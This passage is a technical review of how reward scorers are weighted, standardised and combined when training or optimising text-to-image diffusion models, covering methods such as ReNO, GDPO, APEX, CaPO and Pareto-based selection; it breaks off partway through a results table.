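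$$R'(x, c_0) = \frac{e^{R(x, c_0)/\tau}}{e^{R(x, c_0)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{R(x, c_j)/\tau}}.$$

This score always lies between 0 and 1 and is high only when the image fits its own prompt much better than the alternatives. The scale must still be chosen, now through the constant $\tau$. If an image scores 0.23 for its own prompt and 0.21 for a single contrasting one, then $\tau = 1$ gives 0.505, close to a coin toss, while $\tau = 0.01$ gives 0.88.

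Kim and colleagues say that plain averaging works best when the scorers are of similar quality, and they average ImageReward and PickScore. For some groups of prompts, they also subtract a penalty when the two disagree. They tested the result on 27,500 images that annotators had labelled as matching or not matching the prompt. The main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen matching image above a non-matching one. PickScore alone reached 0.764, rescaling raised it to 0.780, and adding ImageReward raised it to 0.822.

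The assumption that the scorers are similar in quality holds for some prompts but not others. On prompts that combine two objects, ImageReward's AUROC was 0.774 and PickScore's was 0.785. On prompts about the number of objects, ImageReward's was 0.657 and PickScore's was 0.731, which is a reason to give PickScore more weight on those prompts.

### Trial and error, and changes during training

A developer can also try several sets of weights and keep the one that produces the best images, judged by eye or with a separate measure. The computing time rises quickly with the number of scorers. With four scorers, fixing one weight and trying five values for each of the others gives 125 combinations. Eyring and colleagues report that running ReNO once on the prompts of T2I-CompBench takes 1.25 days on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, so testing all 125 combinations would take about 156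 days on one processor.

Training takes even more computation per attempt. Yue and colleagues report 116 seconds per iteration on eight H100s, a newer and faster processor. At that speed, a run of 1,500 iterations takes about two days. This helps explain why so many papers compare a few subsets of scorers but don't tune the weights.

Choosing weights by trial and error also requires a measure for comparing the results, and different measures can lead to different weights. In the ReNO ablation, keeping all four scorers gives better colour binding, while setting the weights of ImageReward and CLIPScore to zero gives a better aesthetic score. Any measure used to choose the weights is also no longer an independent check on the result.

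Some recipes, such as the one in *DiffusionNFT*, add scorers in later stages of training. Each added scorer has a weight of zero until then, so the developer has to choose several sets of weights and when to switch between them. This kind of schedule can establish general image quality before training focuses on a narrow skill, but the comparisons in *DiffusionNFT* don't isolate the effect of the order in which scorers are added.

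### Agreement with human ratings

Human ratings can guide the choice more directly. In *CARINOX*, Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025) objected that developers often pick scorers because they are popular. Using images that people had already rated for a benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, they measured how well 12 automatic scorers agreed with those ratings in eight categories of prompts. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

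No scorer was best in every category. On colour, DA Score, which has a network answer questions about each object and its attributes, had a correlation of 0.77, against 0.58 for ImageReward and 0.22 for HPS. On prompts about relations other than position, HPS came first with 0.54. Kasaei and colleagues counted how often each scorer ranked in the top three of a category. ImageReward and VQA Score, which also relies on questions about the image, did so six times each, and HPS and DA Score four times each. These four became the mixture for all prompts. CLIPScore and PickScore, half of ReNO's mixture, never ranked in the top three.

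The ratings determine only which scorers are included, and each one gets a weight of 1. As in ReNO, the method searches for better starting noise, but it computes a separate gradient for each scorer and shrinks any gradient longer than 0.01 to that length. At the start of the search, average gradient lengths range from 2.4 for HPS to 39 for VQA Score, so the cap almost always applies. As a result, each scorer has about the same influence on the noise, whatever its units.

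The weights therefore no longer set a fixed exchange rate between the scorers. Shrinking a gradient from 39 to 0.01 has the same effect as reducing that scorer's weight by the same factor. At the first step, HPS gets about 16 times the weight of VQA Score in raw units, and DA Score about six times. By step 50, the average gradients have changed, and these figures are about 18 and 25. The last stage of the method runs the search from five starting noises and keeps the image with the highest sum of raw scores, each with a weight of 1, so "equal weights" means something different in this final choice than it does during the search.

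Kasaei and colleagues also tested other weights, which few papers do. For each category of prompts, they replaced the equal weights with

$$w_i = \frac{4\rho_i}{\sum_j \rho_j},$$

where $\rho_i$ is scorer $i$'s correlation with human ratings in that category. The factor 4 makes the weights add up to 4, as they do when each is 1. Applying the formula to their correlations gives weights such as these:

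| Prompt category | HPS | ImageReward | DA Score | VQA Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.39 | 1.03 | 1.37 | 1.21 |
| Complex prompts | 0.59 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 1.40 |
| Position in three dimensions | 1.15 | 1.10 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Number of objects | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The new weights barely changed the results. The average benchmark score went from 0.554 to 0.560 with SD-Turbo, from 0.555 to 0.554 with SDXL-Turbo and from 0.556 to 0.558 with PixArt-α DMD. The gains were this small even though the experiment used the benchmark's category labels, while a real system would have to guess the category from the prompt. Kasaei and colleagues conclude that equal weights are a strong default.

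That conclusion is fair for their method, but it doesn't show that weights rarely matter. The formula's weights stay between 0.39 and 1.40 across all eight categories, and for counting it hardly changes anything. By comparison, ReNO's converted weights differ by a factor of eight. The test also came after the cap had removed most differences in scale, which remain in a plain sum of raw scores.

The evidence for the choice of scorers is better, though it has confounds. With the noise search alone, before the step that picks among five images, the method averaged 0.554 on SD-Turbo, against 0.515 for ReNO. Seven students who rated images for 200 prompts also scored it higher than ReNO, 0.67 against 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the two methods differ in both their scorers and their treatment of gradients, so these results don't show which difference produced the gain. The scorers were also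 chosen using ratings from the benchmark that served as the main test. On a different benchmark, HRS, the method's lead was larger, 0.428 against 0.355.

Mixing the scorers added less than these comparisons suggest. Optimising DA Score alone gave an average of 0.53, close to the 0.55 for all four scorers, and scored higher on shape (0.81 against 0.73).

### Regression to human choices

Correlations show how well each scorer agrees with people on its own, but not how much it adds to the others. Regression can estimate all the weights together from recorded choices. Let $d_k$ be the lead of one image over another on scorer $k$. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

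$$P(\text{first image preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k d_k\Big),$$

and the best weights are those that make the recorded choices most probable. Statisticians call this logistic regression. *VisionReward* (2024) uses it in a related way. A vision-language model answers a list of yes-or-no questions about an image, and a regression on people's choices between pairs of images gives each answer its weight.

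A made-up case shows how this differs from matching ranges. Suppose one image leads another by 0.02 on HPSv2 but trails by 0.3 on ImageReward. ReNO's weights for these two scorers give $5 \times 0.02 - 0.3 = -0.2$, which corresponds to a 45% chance that people prefer the first image. If 60% of people actually prefer it, the sum should be about 0.41, which requires an HPSv2 weight of about 35 when ImageReward's weight is held at 1. Thousands of varied pairs can determine both weights, which a single pair can't do.

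Fitted weights also account for differences in units. If PickScore is a hundred times larger in one codebase than in another, the regression returns a weight a hundred times smaller. The weights can also be read directly as the exchange rate between scores that best predicts what people chose in the data.

Regression weights that fit ordinary images well can still be poor for optimisation. When two scorers agree on nearly every recorded pair, as scorers with the same backbone may, shifting weight from one to the other barely changes the regression's predictions. Optimisation may then produce unusual images on which the two scorers disagree, and the combined score for those images depends heavily on how the weight is split.

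### Leaving the choice to the user

The remaining approach is to let users set the weights. Eyring and colleagues offer a slider for each scorer in the public demo of ReNO. They advise raising the weight of ImageReward to make images follow the prompt more closely, and that of HPS or PickScore to make them more attractive. The ablation broadly supports this advice.

The sliders also limit the choice of weights. In lucaeyring's code, ImageReward's weight can go up to 5, five times its default, while HPS's can go up to 10, only twice its default. On the 0-to-1 scale, HPS's maximum weight is 2.0, half of ImageReward's default of 4.0. A user who mainly wants attractive pictures therefore has to lower ImageReward's weight as well as raise HPS's, which isn't obvious from the numbers on the screen.

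ReNO has to repeat its search whenever a user moves a slider, and each search takes 25 to 60 seconds in the demo. *ParetoSlider* (2026) moves this work into training by teaching a single model to respond to a preference vector, a list of numbers that sets the balance between the scorers. The user can change the vector with each image. In tests on image generation, image editing and video, this model matched or exceeded several models, each with its own fixed weights.

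With such a model, a developer no longer has to pick one balance for everyone. But users need to know what they are trading off, and a slider marked "HPS" means little to someone who has never heard of the scorer. *ParetoSlider* presents controls for non-experts as a possible next step.

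## Does a scorer's weight tell how much it counts?

A scorer's weight shows how much one point of its score adds to the weighted sum, but not how many points separate one image from another. Group-relative training compares each image only with others made from the same prompt. A scorer that gives all of them nearly the same score therefore has almost no effect on which images the training favours, even if its weight is large.

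### Effective influence

A scorer's effective influence is the share of the variation in the mixture that it accounts for. Covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, gives a simple formula for it. The variance of the mixture $R = \sum_k w_k R_k$ is its covariance with itself, and the covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances:

$$\text{Var}(R) = \text{Cov}\Big(\sum_k w_k R_k,\ R\Big) = \sum_k w_k\,\text{Cov}(R_k, R).$$

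Dividing both sides by $\text{Var}(R)$ gives one share per scorer, and the shares add up to 1:

$$s_k = \frac{w_k\,\text{Cov}(R_k, R)}{\text{Var}(R)}, \qquad \sum_k s_k = 1.$$

If the scores are uncorrelated and scorer $k$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma_k$ within the group, the share becomes

$$s_k = \frac{w_k^2 \sigma_k^2}{\sum_j w_j^2 \sigma_j^2}.$$

Suppose two uncorrelated scorers each have a weight of 1, but their standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.01. Their variances are 0.09 and 0.0001, so the first scorer accounts for 0.09/0.0901, or 99.9%, of the variance of the weighted sum. Such a gap can easily arise between a pass-or-fail check and PickScore. A check that 90% of images pass has a standard deviation of 0.3, while average PickScores on the smaller scale all lie between about 0.20 and 0.23.

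Small changes to the weights barely change the second scorer's share. Doubling its weight raises its share from 0.1% to 0.4%, and multiplying the weight by ten raises the share to 10%. The second scorer needs 30 times the weight of the first to have an equal share.

The shares also change during training while the weights stay fixed. Once every image in a group passes the check, the check's scores have a standard deviation of zero, and the images' ranking depends only on the other scorer. A share can be negative. If the two scores in the example had a correlation of −0.5, the second scorer's share would be about −1.6%, so images with high combined scores would tend to get lower scores from the second scorer.

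### ReNO's weights in practice

Eyring and colleagues did runs that left out one scorer at a time, which allow a rough estimate of how much each scorer counts in a real mixture. The figures below, for SD-Turbo, are the average rise in each score when it was left out, multiplied by its usual weight in ReNO.

| Scorer | Weight | Average rise | Weight × rise | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
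| ImageReward | 1.0 | 0.691 | 0.691 | 69% |
| HPSv2 | 5.0 | 0.044 | 0.220 | 22% |
| PickScore | 0.05 | 1.204 | 0.060 | 6% |
| CLIPScore | 1.0 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 3% |

HPSv2 and CLIPScore have equal weights after conversion to a 0-to-1 scale, but HPSv2 contributes almost seven times as much here because its score rose by 22% of its usual range, while CLIPScore rose by only 3% of its own. The shares also depend on the generator. ImageReward's share is 58% with PixArt-α DMD and 63% with SDXL-Turbo, and CLIPScore's is 7% with PixArt-α DMD and 3% with SDXL-Turbo.

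These shares are only a rough guide, because the four rises come from four separate runs, and each scorer's rise was measured in a run that optimised only the other three. The shares therefore reflect how far the scorers agree as well as how much each one counts. A scorer would probably rise more if it were included. In the earlier comparison on compositional prompts, CLIPScore rose by 0.075 when it was one of the four scorers optimised, more than twice the 0.033 in the table, although the prompts were different.

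A rise in a score's average shows how far the optimisation moved that score. It doesn't show the score's share of the variation, or how much the score separated better candidates from worse ones during the optimisation.

### Standardising each score before adding

The most direct remedy is to give every scorer the same spread within each group. For image $i$ and scorer $k$,

$$A_{k,i} = \frac{R_{k,i} - \text{mean}_k}{\text{std}_k}, \qquad A_i = \sum_k w_k A_{k,i},$$

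where the mean and standard deviation cover all the images in the group. This is how Xue and colleagues combine scorers, and *Multi-GRPO* (2025) uses the same approach against what it calls "reward-mixing". Multiplying a scorer's output by 100 no longer changes anything. In the example above, the two scorers now have equal shares.

Even after standardising, the scorers' shares aren't proportional to their weights. Two uncorrelated standardised scorers with weights of 2 and 1 have shares of 80% and 20%, because the formula squares the weights. Standardising also doesn't correct for overlap. Suppose three standardised scorers have equal weights, and two of them correlate at 0.8 with each other but not with the third. The two similar scorers then account for 39% each and the third for 22%. Overlap matters for PickScore and HPSv2, which share a backbone.

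*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to standardise each reward before summing. Its example has two pass-or-fail rewards and a group of two answers. If one answer fails both tests and the other passes one, the sums are (0, 1), and the usual group-relative formula gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. Sums of (0, 2) and (1, 2) give the same advantages, so an answer that passes both tests gets no more credit than one that passes a single test.

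With separate standardisation, each test on which the answers differ contributes −0.71 for one answer and 0.71 for the other. The advantages for (0, 1) stay the same, but those for (0, 2) become −1.41 and 1.41. GDPO then standardises the totals again over the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Leaving out this step occasionally caused training to fail.

Most image scorers return continuous numbers and rarely produce ties, so the exact collapse matters less for them than when a vision-language model checks an image against a list of yes-or-no points. *APE* (2026) uses GDPO with such checklists to train a system that rewrites prompts for image models.

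The experiments by Liu, Dong and colleagues cover only language models. On a tool-calling task, they trained a small model five times with each method. Standardising the sum gave an average accuracy of 30.2%, with 76.3% of answers correctly formatted, while GDPO gave 32.8% and 80.7%. When they dropped the division by the standard deviation, the model produced no correctly formatted answers.

Their work also shows that equalising the spread doesn't guarantee control over the outcome. In a mathematics task, one reward was for correct answers and the other was for answers of at most 4,000 tokens, which was much easier to achieve. Lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit, even with GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. A scorer's effective influence is its share of the training signal, but even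 a small share may be enough to reach an easy goal.

### Win rates and ranks

Another remedy replaces scores with predicted preferences. Lee, Li and colleagues, in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, call their method CaPO. They generate $N$ images for a prompt and use the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate how often people would prefer each image to the others:

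$$\hat{R}_k(x_i, c) = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \sigma\big(R_k(x_i, c) - R_k(x_j, c)\big).$$

They then average the results over the scorers with equal weights. Every win rate lies between 0 and 1, and a near-tie gives a value close to 0.5.

A simpler version uses only ranks. An image that scores higher than $m$ of the other $N-1$ images on a scorer gets $m/(N-1)$. Without ties, every scorer has the same spread in every group, and changing a scorer's scale doesn't affect the result as long as the order stays the same. But ranks ignore the size of the differences, so a tiny gap between two images adjacent in rank counts as much as a huge one.

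The four ocean paintings from the first section show how these methods differ. The second group in the table has the same scores divided by 100.

| Raw scores | Standardised | Win rates | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, −1.4, −2.0 | 1.11, 0.84, −0.70, −1.25 | 0.80, 0.73, 0.31, 0.17 | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 |
| 0.006, 0.003, −0.014, −0.020 | 1.11, 0.84, −0.70, −1.25 | 0.504, 0.503, 0.497, 0.495 | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 |

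Only the win rates show that the images in the second group are almost tied. This works if the scorer's unit has its Bradley–Terry meaning. If someone had divided the scores by 100, as some codebases do with PickScore, the win rates would wrongly suggest that people had no preference. Lee and colleagues used two scorers that were not trained with Bradley–Terry, VQAscore for prompt fit and VILA for aesthetics, and had to adjust both before computing win rates.

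Equal weights on win rates also don't guarantee equal influence, because a scorer that predicts stronger preferences still has a wider spread. This difference in influence is easier to defend than one caused by units, if the predictions are accurate.

Lee and colleagues trained two base models on pairs chosen from 16 images per prompt, using VQAscore, VILA and a general preference scorer called MPS. One method paired the images with the highest and lowest sum of win rates. The other took the preferred image from the upper Pareto frontier, where no image is beaten on all the scorers at once, and the rejected image from the lower one. With Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the trained model's images beat the base model's on VILA in 57.0% of comparisons when the sum was used to choose pairs, and in 69.3% when the frontiers were used. The frontiers' advantage over the sum was smaller on MPS (59.0% against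 57.8%) and VQAscore (55.7% against 54.3%).

The summed win rates therefore left room for improvement, especially on aesthetics. But all three judges were also training scorers, and both methods used win rates, so the comparison doesn't show whether win rates work better than raw scores.

### When the images barely differ

A drawback of standardising, shown in the second row of the table, is that it gives a group of nearly identical images advantages as large as those of a group with clear differences. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this the "illusory advantage" and consider it a root cause of reward hacking. The advantages keep their normal size in a near-tied group because the score differences shrink along with the group's standard deviation $\sigma$, which the advantage formula divides by. The problem is that random errors can make up most of those differences. Wang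 and colleagues instead conclude from the division by $\sigma$ that the training gradient grows in proportion to $1/\sigma$, but this holds only for score differences of a fixed size.

Suppose a scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.005. If the real differences between images have a standard deviation of 0.02, errors account for about 6% of the variance in the scores. If the real differences have a standard deviation of 0.002, errors account for 86%. Standardising makes the advantages equally large in both cases.

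Standardising scores within a group can make a mixture worse. In a plain sum, a scorer that gives the images almost identical scores contributes almost nothing, which may be right. After standardising, it contributes as much as a scorer whose scores differ clearly. A small standard deviation within a group can mean that the scorer uses small units or that the images are alike, and it's impossible to tell which from the group alone.

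The standard deviation over many prompts is more informative. According to *CANDOR* (2026), Flow-GRPO's code subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Doing the same for each scorer before adding the scores would remove most differences in units while keeping the advantages small in near-tied groups. GDPO's final step doesn't achieve this because it comes after each scorer has been standardised within its group.

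Wang and colleagues replace the scores with comparisons. A vision-language model looks at every pair of images in a group and picks the better one, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. They trained FLUX this way with eight images per prompt and tested it on UniGenBench, their own benchmark of 600 prompts, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The model scored 69.5, compared with 61.3 before training and 63.6 when trained on UnifiedReward's scores instead. It also came first on PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, none of which Wang and colleagues had used in training.

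These are large gains, but the experiment changed both the judge and the form of the reward. The comparisons came from UnifiedReward-Think, while the baseline used a different model, UnifiedReward, as its scorer. A run with win rates computed from the baseline scorer's own scores would have separated the two effects. If the baseline runs used Flow-GRPO's batch-wide standard deviation, a small spread within a group can't explain the reward hacking in those runs in the way Wang and colleagues propose.

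Comparisons do not remove noise by themselves either. The method still divides by the group's standard deviation, so a judge that chose at random would usually produce full-sized advantages too. The benefit depends on the judge comparing two similar images more reliably than it scores them one at a time.

### APEX: standardised scores and changing weights

*APEX* (2026) standardises the scores and changes their weights during training. It identifies two reasons why fixed weights can fail. The first is "variance hijacking", in which a scorer whose outputs vary widely dominates the training signal even when all the weights are equal.

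The second is conflict between gradients. Let $g_k$ be the direction in which a small change to the model raises the average of score $k$ fastest. A training step follows the weighted sum of these directions, so with step size $\eta$ the change in score $k$ is approximately

$$\eta \sum_{l} w_l\, g_k \cdot g_l.$$

The dot product $g_k \cdot g_l$ of two scorers' gradients is negative when the scorers pull the model in opposing directions. Suppose the two gradients have lengths of 3 and 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.5. With equal weights, the second score falls because the first scorer's gradient lowers it 1.5 times as much as its own gradient raises it. The second score rises only if its scorer has more than 60% of the total weight.

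To handle unequal spread, APEX standardises each scorer within the group and then standardises the weighted sum of the results. The second step keeps the size of the updates stable when the weights change or the scorers stop agreeing. In the experiment, the variance of the weighted sum fell from about 0.40 to 0.28 during training. Without the second step, this fall would have weakened the updates.

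The weights come from a priority for each scorer, the product of three factors:

$$\Psi_k = \underbrace{\frac{\lVert g_k \rVert}{\sum_l \lVert g_l \rVert}}_{\text{learning potential}} \times \underbrace{\Big(1 + \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{l \neq k} \min(0, \cos\phi_{kl})\Big)}_{\text{conflict}} \times \underbrace{\Big(1 + \max\Big(0, \frac{U_k - \bar{R}_k}{U_k}\Big)\Big)}_{\text{need}}.$$

Here $\phi_{kl}$ is the angle between two gradients, $\bar{R}_k$ the current average score and $U_k$ an estimate of the best achievable score. A scorer gets a higher priority if its gradient is large, if it conflicts little with the others and if its score has far to rise. A softmax then turns the priorities into positive weights that add up to 1:

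$$w_k = \frac{e^{\Psi_k}}{\sum_l e^{\Psi_l}}.$$

Estimating the gradients adds less than 10% to the training time. The formula guarantees that no weight is more than about 7.4 times another, but there is no proof that training reaches a Pareto-optimal result.

The experiment used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and four scorers: a program that checks the accuracy of text in the image, PickScore, the aesthetic predictor and DeQA, which uses a vision-language model to detect distortions. Every training prompt described a sign with specific words on it. The main baseline added the four scores with equal fixed weights and standardised only the sum.

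| Training | Text accuracy | PickScore | DeQA | Aesthetic score | Hypervolume (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 21.72 | 4.07 | 5.39 | – |
| Text accuracy only | 0.92 | 22.44 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.00 |
| PickScore only | 0.69 | 23.53 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.11 |
| Equal fixed weights | 0.88 | 22.62 | 4.24 | 5.51 | 0.41 |
| APEX | 0.83 | 23.03 | 4.42 | 5.92 | 4.49 |

APEX did better than equal weights on the three measures of preference and quality but worse on text accuracy, as one would expect if the text checker had dominated the equally weighted sum. Training on PickScore alone also reached an aesthetic score of 5.92, with a higher PickScore than APEX but much lower text accuracy.

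The hypervolume in the last column makes the difference look much larger. For a single trained model, it is the product of the four gains over the base model, after each score is divided by a fixed maximum. For APEX this gives

$$0.24 \times \frac{1.31}{26} \times \frac{0.35}{5} \times \frac{0.53}{10} \approx 4.49 \times 10^{-5},$$

almost 11 times the result for equal weights. A product rewards balance, and one very small gain pulls the whole figure down. The aesthetic gain is 4.4 times as large with APEX (0.53 against 0.12), which accounts for more of the ratio than any other measure. A model that improved greatly on three scores and not at all on the fourth would get zero. The choice of starting point matters too: when *APEX* measured hypervolume from early training scores and across ten checkpoints, the advantage was 3.2 times.

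*APEX* reports a single run of each method, so it is unclear how much the results would vary with a different random seed. It also uses untuned weights for the baseline. A lower fixed weight for the text checker might have produced a similar balance, so the paper doesn't test its claim that tuning the weights can't solve the problem.

It is also unclear how much the changing weights contribute. Without the two-stage standardisation, PickScore, DeQA and the aesthetic score stagnated, although the changing weights still did better than fixed ones. Removing any one of the three priority factors lowered the hypervolume over the first 600 steps by 10% to 15%. A test of standardised scores with equal fixed weights would show whether the priorities help at all, but it is missing.

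One reason for doubt is that the priorities can favour the scorer that already dominates. The text checker consistently had large gradients, which raised its priority. Suppose it accounted for 70% of the total gradient length and each of the others for 10%, with no conflicts. With the scores from early in training, the formula would give the text checker a weight of about 0.47, almost twice its equal share. APEX still ended with lower text accuracy than the baseline, so the standardising probably did most of the rebalancing.

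### The same weight at every denoising step

A fixed weight also doesn't change as an image is denoised, although some scores depend mainly on early steps and others on late ones. Chen and colleagues measured this by adding different amounts of noise to good images from a stronger generator and having Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium denoise them. If a score drops sharply once the noise is strong enough to hide the layout, it depends mostly on the early, noisy steps, as ImageReward, GenEval and a text-reading program did. CLIPScore, PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor depended more evenly on all the steps.

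The ReCAST method moves each scorer's weight toward the steps that matter most for that scorer. Each scorer keeps the total weight the developer chose, and every step keeps the same total across scorers. The paper compares ReCAST with constant weights in 15 matched pairs of runs, covering five sets of weights and three random seeds, which is a much stronger test than a single run.

With CLIPScore, HPSv2, PickScore and the text-reading program as the training scorers, ReCAST raised the average weighted sum from 2.867 to 2.920 and won 11 of the 15 pairs. The average of all four held-out scorers also rose. With GenEval in place of the text-reading program, the two methods tied on the training scores, but ReCAST did better on each held-out scorer in 9 or 10 of the 15 pairs. The improvements are modest and vary between seeds, but ReCAST achieved them without changing the scorers' total weights.

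## Which trade-offs can no fixed set of weights make?

One image dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. An image is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative dominates it, so any alternative that is better on one score is worse on another. Choosing a dominated image lowers at least one score without raising any other, so a good selection rule should pick a Pareto-optimal image. The image with the highest weighted sum is always Pareto-optimal if the weights are positive, but some Pareto-optimal images don't have the highest sum under any choice of weights.

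### Three images

Suppose a model can produce three images for a prompt, and two scorers rate each one from 0 to 1. One scorer measures faithfulness (how completely and correctly the image shows what the prompt describes), and the other measures aesthetics.

| Image | Faithfulness | Aesthetics | Sum with weights $w$ and $1-w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | $0.2 + 0.7w$ |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | $0.9 - 0.7w$ |
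| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | $0.5$ |

All three images are Pareto-optimal. At $w = 0.5$, A and B both have a sum of 0.55. Increasing $w$ raises A's sum and decreasing it raises B's, so the highest sum is always at least 0.55, and C never has it.

Suppose someone rejects any image that scores below 0.4 on either measure. They reject A as ugly and B as unfaithful, and accept only C. No weights reproduce that choice, because putting enough weight on faithfulness to rule out B makes the sum pick A, and shifting weight back to aesthetics makes it pick B again.

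A weighted sum can't select C because its score of 0.5 on both measures puts it below the straight line between A and B, where the frontier curves inward. If C scored 0.6 on both, it would be above that line and would win for any $w$ between about 0.43 and 0.57.

A weighted sum lets a high score on one measure offset a low score on another, however low. The gain needed to offset a drop in faithfulness is the same whether it falls from 0.9 to 0.8 or from 0.1 to zero. Fixed weights therefore can't represent someone who rejects any image below a minimum level of faithfulness, regardless of its other scores.

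Standardising the scores within a group doesn't help, because it is equivalent to changing the weights for that group. Weights that change during training, as in APEX, or that depend on the prompt don't help either, because each choice still uses some value of $w$. In group-relative training with equal weights, the three images would get advantages of 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41, so training would make the only acceptable image less likely.

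### What randomness rescues

An image generator is random, however, so it can produce different images for the same prompt. A model that produces A half the time and B half the time averages 0.55 on both scores, which beats a model that always produces C. If models are judged by their average scores, the weighted sum is therefore correct not to favor C.

*ParetoSlider* defines dominance this way, by comparing the average scores of whole models. Weighted sums work much better for averages. Choosing at random which of two models to run, with suitable odds, reaches any point on the line between their average scores. The set of reachable averages is therefore convex, or free of dents, and every Pareto-optimal point of a convex set has the highest weighted sum for some choice of weights. The average of the weighted sums also equals the weighted sum of the averages, so a developer can score images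 one at a time and still optimise the averages.

The weights may still fail to single out the balance a developer wants. At $w = 0.5$, every blend of A and B has the same average sum, and at $w = 0.51$ the best model produces only A. A penalty for leaving the base model makes this jump smooth. Let $\pi$ be the trained model's distribution over images, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ the base model's, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Training then maximises

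$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[R(x,c)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The best distribution is

$$\pi^*(x \mid c) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(x \mid c)\, e^{R(x,c)/\beta}}{Z(c)},$$

where $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rewrite the objective as $\beta \log Z(c) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise.

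Under this formula, C keeps some probability. The table shows the results when the base model produces the three images equally often and the scorers have equal weights. The averages for faithfulness and aesthetics are the same by symmetry.

| Model | A | B | C | Average of each score | Images the person rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.533 | 67% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 38.4% | 38.4% | 23.3% | 0.538 | 77% |
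| $\beta = 0.01$ | 49.8% | 49.8% | 0.3% | 0.550 | 99.7% |

Both averages rise with training, and so does the share of images the person rejects. As long as the base model makes A and B equally often, C becomes rarer for every value of $w$ and $\beta$, because the exponential boosts the higher-scoring of A and B more than it reduces the lower-scoring one.

So randomness solves the weighted sum's problem for anyone who cares about averages over many images, such as a developer reporting a benchmark score, but it doesn't help a user who receives one image. In the last row, almost every image falls below 0.4 on one of the scores, even though both averages are well above 0.4.

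How much this matters in practice depends on how often real images leave such a dent. If the model can also make an image that scores 0.7 on both measures, the sum will select it. In CaPO's results, pairs from the Pareto frontiers worked better than pairs chosen by a sum. This suggests that sums miss useful images, but it doesn't show that dents were the cause.

### Selecting Pareto-optimal images

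Instead of adding the scores, a developer can keep every image that no other image dominates. Lee, Li and colleagues (2024) apply this to reinforcement learning in *Parrot*. They object that hand-tuning weights becomes impractical as the number of scorers grows, and that a model may then sacrifice relevance to the prompt for looks. Parrot generates a batch of images for a prompt and scores them for aesthetics, human preference, prompt match and positive emotional tone. It compares every pair, discards the dominated images and updates the model only on the rest. The same updates train a second network that adds detail to the user's prompt.

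In the three-image example, Parrot would keep A, B and C because all three are Pareto-optimal. Its filter removes an image only if another image scores at least as high on every scorer and higher on at least one. Someone with a minimum standard would need a separate rule to reject A and B.

The filter also removes fewer images as scorers are added. If the scores were independent, an average of about 2.9 of every 10 images would remain with two scorers, 5.1 with three and 6.9 with four. An image can avoid being dominated by doing unusually well on just one score, and more scorers give it more chances to do so. Real scorers tend to agree with each other, so the filter removes more images than these figures suggest.

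Parrot still has to weight the scores of the surviving images. Lee and colleagues put a marker for one scorer at a time in front of the prompt, and the updates for those images favour that scorer. At generation time, the prompt includes all the markers, or only some of them if the user wants a different balance. *ParetoSlider* describes Parrot as limited to one fixed trade-off, which slightly overstates the limit, although each marker can only be on or off.

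*POCA* makes a similar change for models that put text into images. It reports that reinforcement learning on a weighted sum is often unstable for this task. Its method selects the Pareto-optimal set and uses a schedule to choose training prompts.

Ba and colleagues use the frontier as a target instead of a filter. Before training, the base model makes 50 images for each prompt, and the scores of the non-dominated ones become that prompt's targets. During training, optimal transport pairs the scores of new images with these targets, keeping the total distance between pairs as small as possible. The loss is the squared distance between the paired scores, and its gradient passes back through the scorers into the generator. Since the matching covers all the targets, training would move some new images' scores toward C's in the three-image example.

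Their explanation of what goes wrong with a sum is less convincing. They write the usual loss as a constant minus the weighted sum, and argue that the constant is too high for prompts on which no good image can score that well. But a constant doesn't affect the gradient, so its value can't matter. The relevant difference is that a sum always rewards a higher score, while the gradient of a squared distance falls to zero once an image reaches its target.

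*Strong Reward Only*, which describes the same method and has the same main results, concludes that "multi-reward optimization does not inherently prevent reward hacking" and that the reliability of the scorers is critical. Ba and colleagues describe a training run that supports this. They began with four scorers and had a vision-language model, GPT-4o, inspect the images every 100 steps. At step 200, GPT-4o found oversaturated colours and vertical stripes typical of HPS, so the system dropped that scorer and returned to step 100. At step 600, GPT-4o found the blurring typical of CLIP, and the system dropped CLIP too. The other three scorers were active when the first fault appeared and had not prevented it.

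The two remaining scorers, ICT and HP, had predicted human choices correctly 87.6% and 88.5% of the time, compared with 72.9% for HPS and 60.3% for CLIP. The same research group created ICT, HP and one of the two test datasets, so the two scorers' lead may be smaller on other data.

Ba and colleagues measure success by counting the images that beat the base model's images on every score. This count suits the single-image problem better than an average does. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, with weights in the order ICT, HP, CLIP, HPS.

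| Training | Better on ICT | Better on HP | Better on both | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
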